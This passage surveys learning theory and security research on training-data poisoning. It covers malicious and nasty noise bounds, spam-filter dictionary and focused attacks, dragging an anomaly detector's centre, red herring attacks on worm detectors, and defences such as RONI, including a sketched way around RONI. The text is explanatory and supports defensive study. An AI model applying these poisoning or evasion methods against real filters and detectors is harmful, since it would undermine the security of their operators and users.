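With limited data he needs some room to spare. Kearns and Li prove that η below ε/4 is enough. The correct rule then disagrees with less than ε/4 of the records on average, while a rule with error ε or more disagrees with at least 3ε/4 of one of the streams. The officer takes any rule that disagrees with at most ε/2 of each, halfway between. To be safe against bad luck, he needs

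m = (24/ε)(ln N + ln(2/δ))

records in each stream for N candidate rules. With his original figures (ε = 0.2, δ = 0.02, a thousand rules), he can tolerate almost 5 per cent of malicious records if he has about 1,400 smugglers and as many innocents to learn from. Honest data took 55 travellers. The factor of 24 comes from a rough bound, so he could probably manage with fewer. He does not have to know η exactly, either.

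This assumes that the learner can find a rule with few enough disagreements, which may take an enormous amount of computing. Kearns and Li also give a method that uses a fast algorithm that works on clean data. The method runs the algorithm on many fresh batches of examples, since eventually a batch will contain no errors. It then tests all the resulting rules on another sample and keeps the one with the fewest disagreements.

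The method is wasteful. To get within ε/8 of the correct rule half the time, the simple learner for a thousand rules needs about 300 clean records. If 1.9 per cent of records are false, only about one batch in 320 is clean, and the officer would need about a million records to be confident of one good run. But the method works for any class that a fast learner can handle, whatever form the errors take.

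### When the officer sees only smugglers

Valiant's officer, who learned from smugglers alone, could tolerate one false record in 201, while Theorem 1 allows almost one in eleven at the same target error. Kearns and Li show that a learner who sees only positive examples faces a much stricter limit than the one in Theorem 1. For rules that list conditions on n traits, η must be below ε/(n − 1).

Suppose one of the officer's twenty traits marks every smuggler, and the other nineteen have nothing to do with smuggling. Nine in ten genuine smugglers have all twenty traits. The rest each lack one irrelevant trait, and each of the nineteen is missing equally often. The adversary files false records of smugglers who lack only the relevant trait.

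At η = 1/191, every trait is missing from exactly one record in 191, and the other 171 records show all twenty traits. Nothing in the file singles out the trait that matters. The officer can't insist on all twenty, because he would then miss 10 per cent of genuine smugglers. He has to let at least one trait go. If he happens to choose the one that matters, he may accuse every innocent traveller, since the innocents may all be people who lack just that trait. At best this happens about one time in twenty, which is more than the 2 per cent chance of failure he was prepared to accept. (For this reason, the theorem assumes that δ is small.)

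So Valiant's threshold of one in 201 is nearly the best any learner can do without records of innocent travellers. A few uncorrupted records of them would be enough to settle the question.

The adversary in this example only puts records of innocent travellers in the wrong file, which a careless colleague could also do. Kearns and Li point out that the same limit therefore holds for random classification noise when the learner sees only positive examples, although a learner who sees both positive and negative examples can tolerate a noise rate of almost 50 per cent.

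They also give a case in which the second file lets a fast learner tolerate more errors. Suppose that whether somebody smuggles depends only on how many of the traits he has. For each number from 0 to 20, the officer counts the smugglers and innocents with that many traits and goes with the majority. Genuine travellers with, say, seven traits all belong in one file, so the smaller of the two counts cannot exceed the number of false records with seven traits. Across all the numbers, then, the officer's rule disagrees with no more records than there are false ones. This method tolerates an error rate of ε/8 however many traits there are. With the file of smugglers alone, the limit is again ε/(n − 1).

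### The price of working near the limit

Between ε/4 and ε/(1 + ε), learning is still possible but takes more data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, the conference version of a 1999 paper by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, works out how much. Write Δ for the distance to the limit, so that η = ε/(1 + ε) − Δ. Every learner then needs a number of examples of order

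ε/Δ² + d/Δ,

where d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, the largest number of objects that its rules can label in every possible way. It measures how varied the rules are, and it can be finite even if there are infinitely many of them.

The first term comes from telling the two worlds apart. In the single-stream example, the genuine disputed records exceed the false ones by a share of (1 + ε)Δ. With ε = 0.10 and Δ = 0.01, one label appears on 9.2 per cent of the records and the other on 8.1 per cent. Chance moves each share by about √(ε/m) in a sample of m records, so the officer needs around ε/Δ² = 1,000 records to detect the difference. Halving Δ, the distance from the limit, quadruples the number he needs.

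Minimising disagreements is no longer the best method. Close to the limit, it needs at least on the order of dε/Δ² examples, because the opponent can mislead it on each of the d objects separately. For the class of all labellings of d objects, the paper gives another algorithm that needs only the unavoidable number, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 100 and the figures above, that is about 11,000 examples, compared with 100,000 for minimising disagreements. Both figures are only orders of magnitude, because the bounds omit constants.

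### What a coin toss is worth

So far the officer has had to settle on one fixed rule. Suppose he may instead toss a fresh coin each time he meets a disputed traveller. He will then be wrong about half of them in both worlds, which gives an error of ε/2 instead of ε. (Choosing between rules A and B with a single toss would not do. He would be wrong about all the disputed travellers half the time.)

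Kearns and Li remark that their results also hold for hypotheses that toss coins, but the proof of Theorem 1 does not carry over with the same limit, as the officer's coin shows. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found the right figure. According to *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026), they proved that no learner can get its error below

½ · η/(1 − η),

and that a learner with randomised hypotheses can come as close to this as it likes. At η = 1/11 the floor drops from 10 per cent to 5. Put the other way, an officer who will accept 10 per cent error can tolerate nearly one false record in six instead of one in eleven.

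The 1999 learner needed more examples than there are distinct objects to classify, which is impractical when the objects are emails or photographs. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* removes this requirement. For any class of VC dimension d, its learner needs on the order of d/γ² examples to get within any margin γ of the error floor. The learner also runs efficiently if it has access to a procedure that minimises disagreements, though no fast procedure is known for many classes.

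A customs service might object to an officer who tosses coins to decide disputed cases. The coin tosses reduce the average number of mistakes, but each of those decisions still has no evidence behind it.

### The learner commits first

Theorem 1 describes a zero-sum game. The learner picks an algorithm, and the opponent picks the correct rule, the distribution of genuine examples and the false records. PAC learning requires one algorithm that works whatever the opponent chooses, so the learner moves first and the opponent responds knowing the algorithm.

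If the algorithm always ends with a fixed rule, the opponent can work out which rule the officer will choose when he sees the balanced file, then make the other one true. The officer then loses the full η/(1 − η). If he instead flips a coin for each disputed traveller, the opponent has no predictable choice to exploit, and the officer loses half as much. Flipping a coin helped the laboratory in the same way when it had to choose which session to recheck.

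The opponent can also guarantee this half. It tosses a secret coin to decide whether A or B is true and balances the file as before. Even if the officer knows the whole plan except the result of the toss, his average error is ½ · η/(1 − η) however he labels the disputed travellers. When both players can toss coins, neither gains by moving second, and going first hurts the officer only if he has to name a fixed rule.

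### Is the opponent too strong?

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) counts malicious noise among the most difficult noise models, but learners may never face such an opponent in practice. A faulty modem doesn't know the correct rule, and even a saboteur is unlikely to know the learner's internal state or have unlimited computing power. Theorists who assume such an opponent may give up on manageable problems. With this contrast in mind, Angluin and Laird stressed that a learner can overcome much higher error rates if the errors are more predictable.

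Kearns and Li answered that assuming predictable errors is hard to justify in a real computing environment. If a line fails for a minute and corrupts every example sent in that time, a learner built for independent label flips has no guarantee. Building the learner for malicious noise gives it a guarantee against both independent flips and this kind of failure, provided errors are rare enough. They found some encouragement in their own results, which showed that the learner can make up for errors of any kind if somebody can keep the error rate low.

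The proof contains a better answer. The adversary that defeats the officer uses hardly any of its powers. It files the same false traveller over and over, without computing anything or looking at what the officer has learned so far. It does need to know which rule is true and which travellers are in dispute, but a smuggling ring would know both. Theorem 1 would still hold if the adversary had no computing power and could not see what the officer had learned.

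The objection is stronger when applied to the population. The proof relies on a specially chosen set of travellers as well as chosen false records, with the disputed group just small enough for the planted records to match the genuine ones in number. If 30 per cent of travellers were in the disputed group, an adversary with one record in eleven could not hide the truth about them, because the genuine records would outnumber the false ones by three to one. A real poisoner cannot choose the population. The theorists assume the worst one because they want a guarantee that holds for any population the learner might face, but an officer who knows that his travellers fall into a few large groups can reasonably expect to do better than Theorem 1 suggests.

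A low corruption rate does not protect against every kind of attack. *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (2019) notes that one could read the results on malicious noise as ruling out PAC learning under poisoning, but that those results require the adversary to corrupt a constant share of the data. The paper's own attacker only removes examples from the training set, adding no false labels, and later alters the inputs to the finished model. For some classes of VC dimension at most n, removing 1/n¹⁰ of the training set lets the later alterations push the error close to 100 per cent. Malicious noise at such a low rate would do almost no harm by itself, since a learner that minimises disagreements can hold its error on unaltered examples to about the noise rate η.

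## The security researchers' view, in which corruption is an attack with a purpose

The adversary in Kearns and Li's proof aims only to make the learner fail. When engineers put learners into spam filters and intrusion detectors, they met opponents with narrower aims. A spammer wants people to read an advertisement, and an intruder wants one attack to pass for ordinary network traffic. Most such opponents can send new data to the learner but cannot change the data it already has, and they have to guess at parts of how it works. But they are stronger than the theorists' adversary in how much data they can contaminate. Sending a hundred thousand messages costs a spammer very little, so the contamination rate can be far higher than any learner could tolerate in theory.

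### Early tests on spam filters

A Bayesian spam filter counts how often each word occurs in a user's spam and in their wanted mail (ham). It combines the counts for the words in a new message into a probability that the message is spam. In the early 2000s, people in the business disagreed about whether spammers could defeat it by padding their messages with innocent words. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that the companies that said this could work sold other kinds of filter, while those who denied it had Bayesian filters of their own. Paul Graham, who did much to popularize the method, argued in 2002 that the most useful innocent words are the names of a person's friends and terms from the person's work, and that spammers have no way to find these out.

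At a conference at MIT in 2004, Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on the Bayesian filter POPFile. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04 per cent of the modified messages got through. In the second, he sent 10,000 padded messages to a single user, each with a remote image that revealed whether the message had arrived. He trained a second Bayesian filter on the results and found a small set of words that would get spam past the first one. So a spammer can discover by experiment which words a recipient's filter treats as innocent, but this method takes thousands of messages per person and fails if the mail program doesn't load remote images.

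Spam researchers called this poisoning, but in today's terms both attacks are evasion, because they change the message the filter has to classify. Henry Stern, Justin Mason and Michael Shepherd tested poisoning in the modern sense in the same year. They added common English words to spam messages, including spam in the filter's training set. The filter's precision, the share of messages labelled spam that really are spam, fell from 84 to 67 per cent in one test and from 94 to 84 per cent in another. Ordinary words had become evidence of spam, so the filter rejected more wanted mail. The three proposed that filters treat as neutral any word an attacker could easily guess.

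Graham-Cumming then tried to make the typical words of spam look less suspicious. One common kind of filter measures how typical a word is of spam by the share of spam messages that contain it. If 300 of 1,000 spam messages contain the word "mortgage", the share is 30 per cent. If a spammer then sends 9,000 more without the word, the share drops to 3 per cent, while the word's frequency in ham stays the same.

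He tested a filter that trained itself on every message it received, using whatever label it had just assigned. He fed it 10,075 messages from his own mail, mixed with spam messages that each contained one random eight-letter word under a real spam header. The filter caught 99.80 per cent of the real spam without the one-word messages, and still caught about 97 per cent when 341,700 of them were added. The attacker had to send more than 3,000 junk messages for each advertisement that got through, and the filter made slightly fewer mistakes on wanted mail than it had without them.

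The junk made up 97 per cent of the mail in this test. By Kearns and Li's theorem, no learner can guarantee anything useful at that rate. The filter kept working because the attacker used only one, fairly weak, kind of false example. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning is real but either impractical or easy to defeat. In this case, the owner could delete rare words from the filter's records or stop it from training on its own decisions.

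### Eight kinds of attack

Stern and his colleagues made the filter block wanted mail, while Graham-Cumming made it admit spam. These aims call for different false examples, and a defence against one may do nothing about the other. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, therefore classified attacks on learners by how the attacker exerts influence, what kind of damage results, and how specific the aim is:

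- A causative attack changes the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for mistakes that the finished learner already makes.
- An integrity attack gets something harmful accepted, such as an intrusion that the detector labels normal. An availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable.
- An attack may be targeted or indiscriminate, and getting any intrusion at all past the detector counts as indiscriminate.

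Poisoning is a causative attack, and evasion is the main exploratory one. Each choice is independent of the others, so there are eight kinds of attack, although the authors describe the range from targeted to indiscriminate as a continuous spectrum. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, illustrate the scheme with a spam filter:

| | Integrity | Availability |
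|---|---|---|
| Causative | Before a campaign, send harmless messages that contain the words of the planned spam | Send spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block normal mail |
| Exploratory | Replace the words that give the spam away with rarer synonyms | Send spam under the victim's address, so that bounces and angry replies flood the victim's inbox |

Their example of a causative integrity attack is a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages use the same words in a different order. Many filters ignore word order, so a filter that learns the earlier message is harmless will treat the spam as harmless too. The attack is targeted if the spammer needs that exact spam message to get through, and indiscriminate if any of many variants will do. It works only if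 the filter retrains between the two messages, and it would be harder with a word as suspicious as "Viagra".

Availability attacks can benefit the attacker, even though they may look like vandalism. A dishonest merchant could make a competitor's spam filter discard orders from customers. A spammer could make a filter hide so much wanted mail that the user switches it off and sees the advertisements again.

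### The causative game

The 2010 paper also describes an attack as a game between a defender and an attacker. A causative attack goes as follows:

1. The defender chooses a learning procedure H, which turns any training set into a classifier.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure for influencing the training data and another for influencing the cases on which the classifier will be tested.
3. The first of these procedures fixes the training distribution, and chance draws a training set X from it.
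4. The defender's procedure produces the classifier f = H(X).
5. The attacker's second procedure, which may use X and f, fixes the distribution of test cases, and chance draws a test set E from it.
6. Each test case x with true label y costs the defender C(x, f(x), y). The defender's loss is the total.

In an exploratory attack, the training distribution is fixed and the attacker chooses only how to generate the test cases. Dalvi and colleagues had already studied evasion as a game in 2004, in which the attacker incurs a penalty for every change to a message.

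The cost function C represents the attacker's purpose. In an integrity attack, C assigns high costs to harmful inputs that the classifier accepts, and in an availability attack, to legitimate inputs that it rejects. In a targeted attack, only a few inputs have a high cost. Learning theorists usually weight all mistakes equally and test the learner on clean examples. In the security researchers' model, the attacker can also choose the test cases, as a spammer does when he poisons a filter and then writes an advertisement that the filter will accept.

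Barreno and colleagues assume for simplicity that the game is zero-sum, though they say their arguments don't depend on this. They also cautiously assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and, in many cases, some or all of the training data. But they recognize practical limits on the attacker. For instance, an attacker often can't choose the labels, because somebody checks the training examples by hand.

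The rules don't specify how much of the training data the attacker controls. In Kearns and Li's model, he has arbitrary control over a share η. He might instead have a slight influence on all the data. If he controls everything, it's hard to see how the learner could learn anything useful, but she can still run several classifiers with different weaknesses and give more weight to those that have done well so far. Over many rounds, some methods of this kind do almost as well on average as the best single classifier, whatever the attacker sends, but that helps only if at least one of the classifiers is any good.

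### Dragging the centre

Barreno and colleagues worked out in 2006 how much data an attacker needs against one simple detector. The detector represents each network event as a point in space and learns only from normal traffic. It takes the mean of its training points as the centre and accepts any new point within a fixed radius R. It adds accepted points to its training set, which shifts the mean, and discards the rest. An intruder wants the detector to accept a point that is currently outside that radius.

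He can't simply send points near his target, because the detector would discard them. The most useful point that it will still accept lies exactly on the boundary, on the line from the centre to the target. If the detector holds n points, adding this one moves the centre by R/(n + 1). The boundary moves with it, so the attacker can place his next point slightly further out. That point moves the centre by R/(n + 2), because the training set has grown. After i points, the centre has moved, in radii,

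D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

Solving for i gives

i ≥ n(e^D − 1).

With n = 1,000, the attacker needs about 1,700 points to move the centre one radius, 6,400 to move it two and 19,000 to move it three. Each further radius multiplies the size of the whole training set by e, or about 2.7, because every point the attacker adds makes the centre harder to move.

The attacker needs even more points if he wants to finish in fewer retrainings. Suppose the detector retrains only at intervals, and he adds a batch of points before each retraining. Every point in a batch has to lie within the old boundary, so each retraining moves the centre by less than one radius, and two retrainings can't move it two radii however many points he adds. The same calculation gives 15,000 points for four retrainings and about 8,300 for ten. The total approaches 6,400 as the number of retrainings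 grows.

Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph, who co-wrote that paper, analysed this detector in a separate one in 2006. In *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) proved the bound again by adding up the steps as above, and called the result surprisingly optimistic. They also showed how much the bound depends on the detector keeping all its past data.

### The price of forgetting

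A detector whose mean includes every past point adapts more and more slowly. Network traffic changes with the time of day and the programs in use, and Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, argue that keeping all past data defeats the main purpose of a detector that updates itself. If every new point instead has a fixed weight of 1/n in the mean, each point on the boundary moves the centre by R/n, and after i such points the centre has moved D = i/n radii.

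| Distance to move the centre | Points needed if the detector remembers everything (n = 1,000) | Points needed if each new point has weight 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | about 200 | 180 |
| 1 radius | about 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | about 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 5 radii | about 147,000 | 5,000 |

The first row is probably the most important in practice. Kloft and Laskov took 2,950 normal requests to a research institute's web server and 20 classes of real attack, and found that the attacks lay about 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. At these distances the exponential has barely grown, so a perfect memory would have helped the defender very little.

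Kloft and Laskov also tried a more selective rule for discarding data, which drops the old point closest to the new one and should preserve the variety of the training set. In simulations with 100 training points, the centre still moved at a steady rate. In two dimensions, the attacker got about as far as against a detector that kept every point, but in a hundred dimensions he moved the centre faster than if each new point had weight 1/n. On the web traffic, an attacker with full control of the incoming data had to replace at most about 35 per cent of the training points.

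The defender does much better if honest traffic keeps arriving during the attack. Suppose a share η of the new points come from the attacker, and the rest are scattered around the original centre. When the centre has moved D radii, an attack point pushes it another R/n outwards, while an honest point pulls it back by DR/n on average. The two effects cancel when η = (1 − η)D, so the centre moves no further on average than

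D = η/(1 − η).

Waiting longer doesn't help the attacker past this point. The same limit applies against a detector with perfect memory, though the attacker approaches it more slowly. In Kearns and Li's model, the same ratio of false to honest data limits the error of a learner that minimises disagreements.

An attacker now needs to control two thirds of the traffic to move the centre two radii. The formula gives thresholds between about 5 and 15 per cent for the attacks on the web server. Kloft and Laskov simulated one of these attacks, with a predicted threshold of 15.2 per cent. It succeeded when the attacker controlled 16 per cent of the traffic and failed at 14 per cent.

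This analysis assumes that the detector accepts every honest point, even when the centre has moved away from them, and that honest traffic doesn't drift. Five per cent of the traffic would be a lot for one attacker to supply on a busy site, but it might be only a few hundred requests on a quiet one.

### False clues for worm detectors

Some security systems learn to recognise a computer worm by finding patterns that samples of its traffic share, then block any traffic that contains those patterns. James Newsome and colleagues attacked such a system, Polygraph, in 2006. One of Polygraph's methods works much like Valiant's customs officer, who kept every condition that all the smugglers in his records met.

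In a red herring attack, the worm's author adds irrelevant features to every copy that the system is likely to collect. The system learns to treat these features as essential to the worm. The author then leaves them out of later copies, which get past the filter.

Every sample in this attack is a real worm with the correct label, but the attacker controls all the positive examples because he wrote the worm. Learning theorists would regard this case as hopeless, yet it arises naturally when a learner is trained on its opponent's behaviour.

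Newsome and colleagues also used irrelevant features for an availability attack. If worm samples contain features of normal traffic, another of Polygraph's methods treats those features as suspicious and blocks legitimate users. Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok attacked Autograph, a system that looks for infected machines and then learns from their traffic, in a similar way. Their attacking machine scanned the network to appear infected, then sent packets resembling requests for a particular service, so Autograph learned to block that service. Perdisci and colleagues, also in 2006, misled signature generators by injecting noise into the training data.

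### Ten messages in a thousand

In 2008, Nelson and colleagues published the most detailed of the early experiments, on SpamBayes, a widely known Bayesian spam filter. Barreno and colleagues described the experiment again in 2010, with a defence. SpamBayes scores each word by roughly the probability that a message containing it is spam, and combines the scores into one for the whole message. It then labels the message spam, ham or unsure.

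The attacker can write anything in the body of a message but has little control over the header. The researchers also assume that his messages enter the training set with the label "spam", which is correct. They tested two attacks, both aimed at availability:

- In the dictionary attack, each message contains a huge list of words, so that the filter comes to associate ordinary language with spam.
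- In the focused attack, the attacker wants the filter to block one particular message, such as a competitor's offer, and fills his spam with words that he expects it to contain.

Rare words make the filter vulnerable. Take an inbox of 1,000 messages, half of them spam, in which a customer's surname occurs in one wanted message and in no spam. The name is good evidence that a message is wanted. After ten dictionary messages arrive, ten of the eleven messages with that name are spam, and the name becomes strong evidence of spam. The score of a word that occurs in 400 messages of each kind hardly changes. But the attacker can put tens of thousands of rare words into each message and change all their scores at once.

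The researchers built their inboxes from a public collection of 92,189 messages, based on the email of the energy company Enron. With about 1,000 training messages and no attack, SpamBayes labelled 97 per cent of wanted mail correctly. The researchers then contaminated 1 per cent of the training set, about ten messages. When these messages contained the words of an ordinary English dictionary, the share of wanted mail labelled correctly fell to 66 per cent. It fell further, to 47 per cent, with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, because they included slang and common misspellings. An idealised attack with every possible word reduced the share to 4.6 per cent.

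In Kearns and Li's model, a learner that minimises disagreements can keep its error to about 1 per cent at this contamination rate. The model assumes that some available rule is perfectly correct, which can't be guaranteed for spam, but the experiment's result is still very far from that figure. Theorists had studied the best possible learner against the worst opponent, while the experiment showed how badly a learner in everyday use could do against a fairly weak attacker who couldn't mislabel his own messages.

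The focused attack works with incomplete knowledge of the target message. An attacker who guessed only 30 per cent of the target's words, and again controlled 1 per cent of the training set, got 70 per cent of target messages labelled spam or unsure. Guessing half the words raised this to 94 per cent. The spam scores of the words he included rose sharply, while those of the words he missed fell only slightly, so a few correct guesses outweighed many omissions.

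### Testing each message for harm

Barreno and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which leaves a message out of the training set if it makes the filter clearly worse. For each new message, the defender trains one filter with it and one without it, and tests both on a quiz set of messages whose labels she already knows. She measures the effects of 50 trusted messages in the same way, and rejects any new message whose effect is more than three standard deviations below their median.

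The table gives the share of wanted messages that SpamBayes labelled correctly when the attacker controlled 1 per cent of the training set. For the focused attacks, the share covers only the messages the attacker was trying to block.

| Attack | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, every possible word | 4.6% | 95% |
| Dictionary, Usenet words | 47% | 95% |
| Dictionary, English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
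| Focused, 30% of words guessed | 30% | 36% |
| Focused, 50% of words guessed | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused, all words guessed | 0% | 21% |

RONI rejected every dictionary message, but only a quarter of the focused messages, even when the attacker knew every word of the target message. A dictionary message makes the filter worse on all kinds of mail, so the damage shows up on the quiz set. A focused message damages the filter's handling of one future message, and the quiz set may contain nothing like it. The attacker's purpose therefore makes a large difference at the same contamination rate of 1 per cent and with the same kind of access to the training data, which is good evidence for the security researchers' decision to treat purpose as part of the model.

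Even without an attack, the defence rejected about 3 per cent of honest messages, and the share of ham labelled correctly fell from 97 to 95 per cent. The share for spam rose from 80 to 87 per cent, perhaps because some ordinary spam confuses the filter in the same way as an attack. Training took about a hundred times as long in the researchers' unoptimised version. They also warned that RONI might reject the first examples of a new type of spam, which the filter most needs to learn from.

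### Slow poisoning and robust statistics

In 2009, Rubinstein, Nelson, Huang and several co-authors studied the poisoning of a detector of unusual traffic in a large network. Such a detector builds a model of normal behaviour from past traffic and flags departures from it. An attacker who influences the traffic during training can therefore make a later attack look normal. He can also do this gradually, adding a little more false traffic before each retraining so that each new model accepts slightly more than the last. Gradual poisoning similarly helped the attacker shift the centre of the simpler detector.

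Their defence, ANTIDOTE, uses methods from robust statistics to limit the influence of extreme traffic on the model. Security researchers thus use tools for chance errors against deliberate attacks. Barreno and colleagues recommend comparing learners by their breakdown points and by how far a small contamination can shift them. They cite David Wagner's 2004 warning that sensor networks often rely on the mean, despite its weakness.

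### Attacks that ignore the defence

These experiments cover only a few systems, mostly with simple learners. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* extended the work to a standard general-purpose classifier in 2012. The filters and detectors of the 2000s also had particular weaknesses, such as how SpamBayes treated rare words, so their error rates are a poor guide to how the same share of false data would affect other systems.

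A more serious problem is that the attackers did not adapt to the defence. In the causative game, the defender chooses a procedure first and the attacker responds to it. RONI is part of that procedure, yet the researchers tested it with dictionary and focused messages designed for a filter without it. An attacker who knew about RONI might notice that it judges each message separately. He could split the 90,000 Usenet words into a hundred lists of 900 and send ten messages with each list, so that every word still appeared in ten spam messages but no single message did much damage.

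Nobody tried this in these experiments, so it is unclear whether it would work. Even if it did, the attacker would need 1,000 messages instead of ten, which would be half of all the training data for an inbox of that size, so RONI might still be worth having. But its perfect record against dictionary attacks doesn't show how it would do against an attacker who knew how it worked.

Kloft and Laskov concluded that experiments can't establish a security guarantee, because security concerns what an attacker might do and not only what happens on average. They wanted proofs about specific attacks on specific learners, like their own for the centre of a cloud of points. Their limit on the attacker's progress holds for any sequence of points he sends, as long as his share of the traffic stays below η. It applies only to one very simple detector and to an attacker who can add data but not change existing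 data.

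## What the attacker sees and which examples it may change

Most attackers in the security experiments could only add data. An attacker with write access to the training database can also read the genuine records before acting and choose which ones to overwrite. Learning theorists have studied these two advantages separately, and one helps the attacker more than the other.

### From Huber's Nature to nasty noise

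Huber's Nature acts before the sample exists, and Valiant's malicious adversary can react only to earlier examples. A stronger adversary reads the complete genuine sample before adding false examples. With 90 genuine examples and η = 0.10, it adds ten false ones. None of these adversaries can choose which genuine examples the learner loses.

Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, let the adversary choose which examples to change. It knows the correct rule, the clean distribution and the learning algorithm. It sees all m genuine examples and replaces the ones it chooses with any examples it likes. The number it replaces must follow a binomial distribution with mean ηm, as if each example had been selected independently with probability η. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* points out that the adversary may replace more examples in the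 samples where this does the most harm, provided the number replaced still follows the binomial distribution across all possible samples.

| Model | What the adversary has seen when it acts | Genuine examples the learner loses |
|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | Nothing of the sample | A random share η |
| Malicious noise | The examples so far | A random share η |
| Adaptive addition | The whole genuine sample | None, as the false ones come on top |
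| Nasty noise | The whole genuine sample | Any share η it chooses |

Each adversary can do roughly what the ones above it can. For instance, a nasty adversary can imitate one that adds examples by choosing at random which examples it changes. But only the nasty adversary can find the two smugglers among 55 travellers and erase them.

Kearns and Li had already mentioned such an opponent, remarking that their adversary could be allowed to modify a fixed share of the whole sample in any manner. Their guarantee for η below ε/4 still holds under this change, but a nasty adversary can defeat every fixed rule at a rate lower than their limit of ε/(1 + ε).

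### Why choosing the victims costs the learner so much

Suppose a customs officer has 1,000 records, with η = 0.10, and two candidate rules that disagree about only one kind of traveller. That kind makes up 20 per cent of the population, so about 200 records describe it, all with the correct label. A nasty adversary changes the label on 100 of them. Whichever rule is true, the file now has 100 of these travellers labelled as smugglers and 100 as innocent. Any fixed rule the officer chooses may be wrong about every traveller of this kind, an error of 0.20.

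A malicious adversary can't do this, because its 100 places fall at random and so overwrite only about 20 of the 200 disputed records. The other 180 outnumber the 100 false ones, and the officer sees the truth. The attack works only if the disputed group is smaller, about 111 records. Random placement then overwrites 11 of them, leaving 100 true records against an equal number of false ones, and the error is 0.11.

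In general, the lowest error that a fixed rule can guarantee is η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise. Each change by the nasty adversary counts twice because it removes a true record about the disputed group and adds a false one, whereas the malicious adversary mostly overwrites records outside that group.

With enough data, the officer can reach an error of 2η by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest records. As under malicious noise, the correct rule disagrees with at most a share η of the records. But the adversary can now also hide a wrong rule's disagreements on a share η of the records. A rule with true error d may then show a disagreement rate of only d − η, so it can have the fewest disagreements only if d − η ≤ η, which means d ≤ 2η.

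The nasty adversary in this example changed only labels. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* confirms that 2η is also the lower bound on a fixed rule's error when the adversary may change nothing else. In the worst case, a dishonest annotator who picks which records to mislabel is therefore as dangerous to a fixed rule as an intruder who can rewrite entire records.

Tossing a coin for each disputed traveller also helps here, cutting the officer's error in the example from 0.20 to 0.10. But a nasty adversary has stronger attacks than the one in the example. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* proves that a learner that has to work under every distribution cannot guarantee an error below 1.5η, or 0.15, even with unlimited data. A learner that knows the clean distribution of descriptions can reduce its error to η, or 0.10.

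Knowing the distribution helps because the learner can notice when some kinds of traveller have become too rare or too common. The learner doesn't need a full description of the distribution, only a trustworthy sample of unlabelled examples that is somewhat larger than the labelled one. For the customs service, that sample would be an honest record of who passes through the gate, made without searching anybody. Such data are often easy to collect, so a defender has good reason to gather some through a channel that the attacker can't reach.

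The error floor for fixed rules also depends on a single description occurring often. If no description is common, the learner can toss a coin in advance for each possible description and keep the results, which gives a fixed rule with about the same error as the randomised one. Identical emails are rare outside mass mailings, so the 2η floor is probably too pessimistic for a spam filter.

### Does it help to have read the data?

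In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) asked whether an adversary gains anything by seeing the sample before making its changes, if the permitted changes stay the same. They call an adversary oblivious if it corrupts the distribution before sampling, and adaptive if it corrupts the sample itself.

The two guarantees differ in the order of their conditions. Against an oblivious adversary, for each corrupted distribution, the learner must succeed on most samples. Against an adaptive adversary, for most samples, the learner must succeed whatever the adversary then does to them. A learner might meet the first requirement but not the second, because every sample could have a different corruption that makes the learner fail.

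Blanc and colleagues give a simple example of this. A program reads the results of many coin tosses and signals if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. On clean data this happens about one time in a hundred, and an oblivious adversary can barely change that rate. An adaptive adversary can count the heads and add as many as 99 more to reach the next multiple of 100. In a sample of 10,000 tosses, it can trigger the signal every time with less than 1 per cent false data.

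The remedy is to collect far more data than the program needs and give it a random part:

1. The learner, which needs n examples, asks for a larger sample of m.
2. The adversary reads all m and corrupts its share.
3. The learner draws n of them at random and ignores the rest.

Suppose m is a million and n is 10,000. The adversary can still fix the number of heads among the million, but the number that reaches the program varies by chance, typically by about 50 either way. This makes every remainder after division by 100 about equally likely, so the signal again occurs about one time in a hundred.

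The same reasoning explains why the method works more widely. An adaptive adversary gains an advantage by fitting its false examples to chance features of the sample. The random draw discards nearly all the genuine examples they were fitted to and includes false ones at about the usual rate η, so the result looks much like a sample from a distribution that the adversary corrupted in advance. The draw has to stay secret until the corruption is over, or the adversary could fit its false examples to the n examples chosen.

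Blanc and colleagues proved that this works for every algorithm if the adversary can only add points. The larger sample has to grow only polynomially with n and with the number of bits needed to write down an example. Some dependence on example length is unavoidable for this method. For example, a program might fail whenever one record contains the names of all the other travellers in its file. Only an adaptive adversary can write that record, provided the record is long enough, and a longer record can hold the names from a larger sample.

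Huber contamination, malicious noise and adaptive addition are therefore equivalent up to a polynomial increase in data. A defender with a method proven to work under Huber contamination can also use it against an attacker who reads the training set and adds to it, but must discard most of the data.

Some learners don't even need the random draw. A statistical query algorithm uses the data only to estimate averages, such as the share of smugglers who are nervous. A small share of false examples can shift an average only a little, whether or not the adversary has seen the rest. Blanc and colleagues showed that such algorithms behave about the same against both adversaries, under all the standard types of corruption. They add that, to their knowledge, every statistical algorithm with a proof of robustness against adversarial noise can be written in this form. That may be why statisticians'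 inattention to the distinction did little harm.

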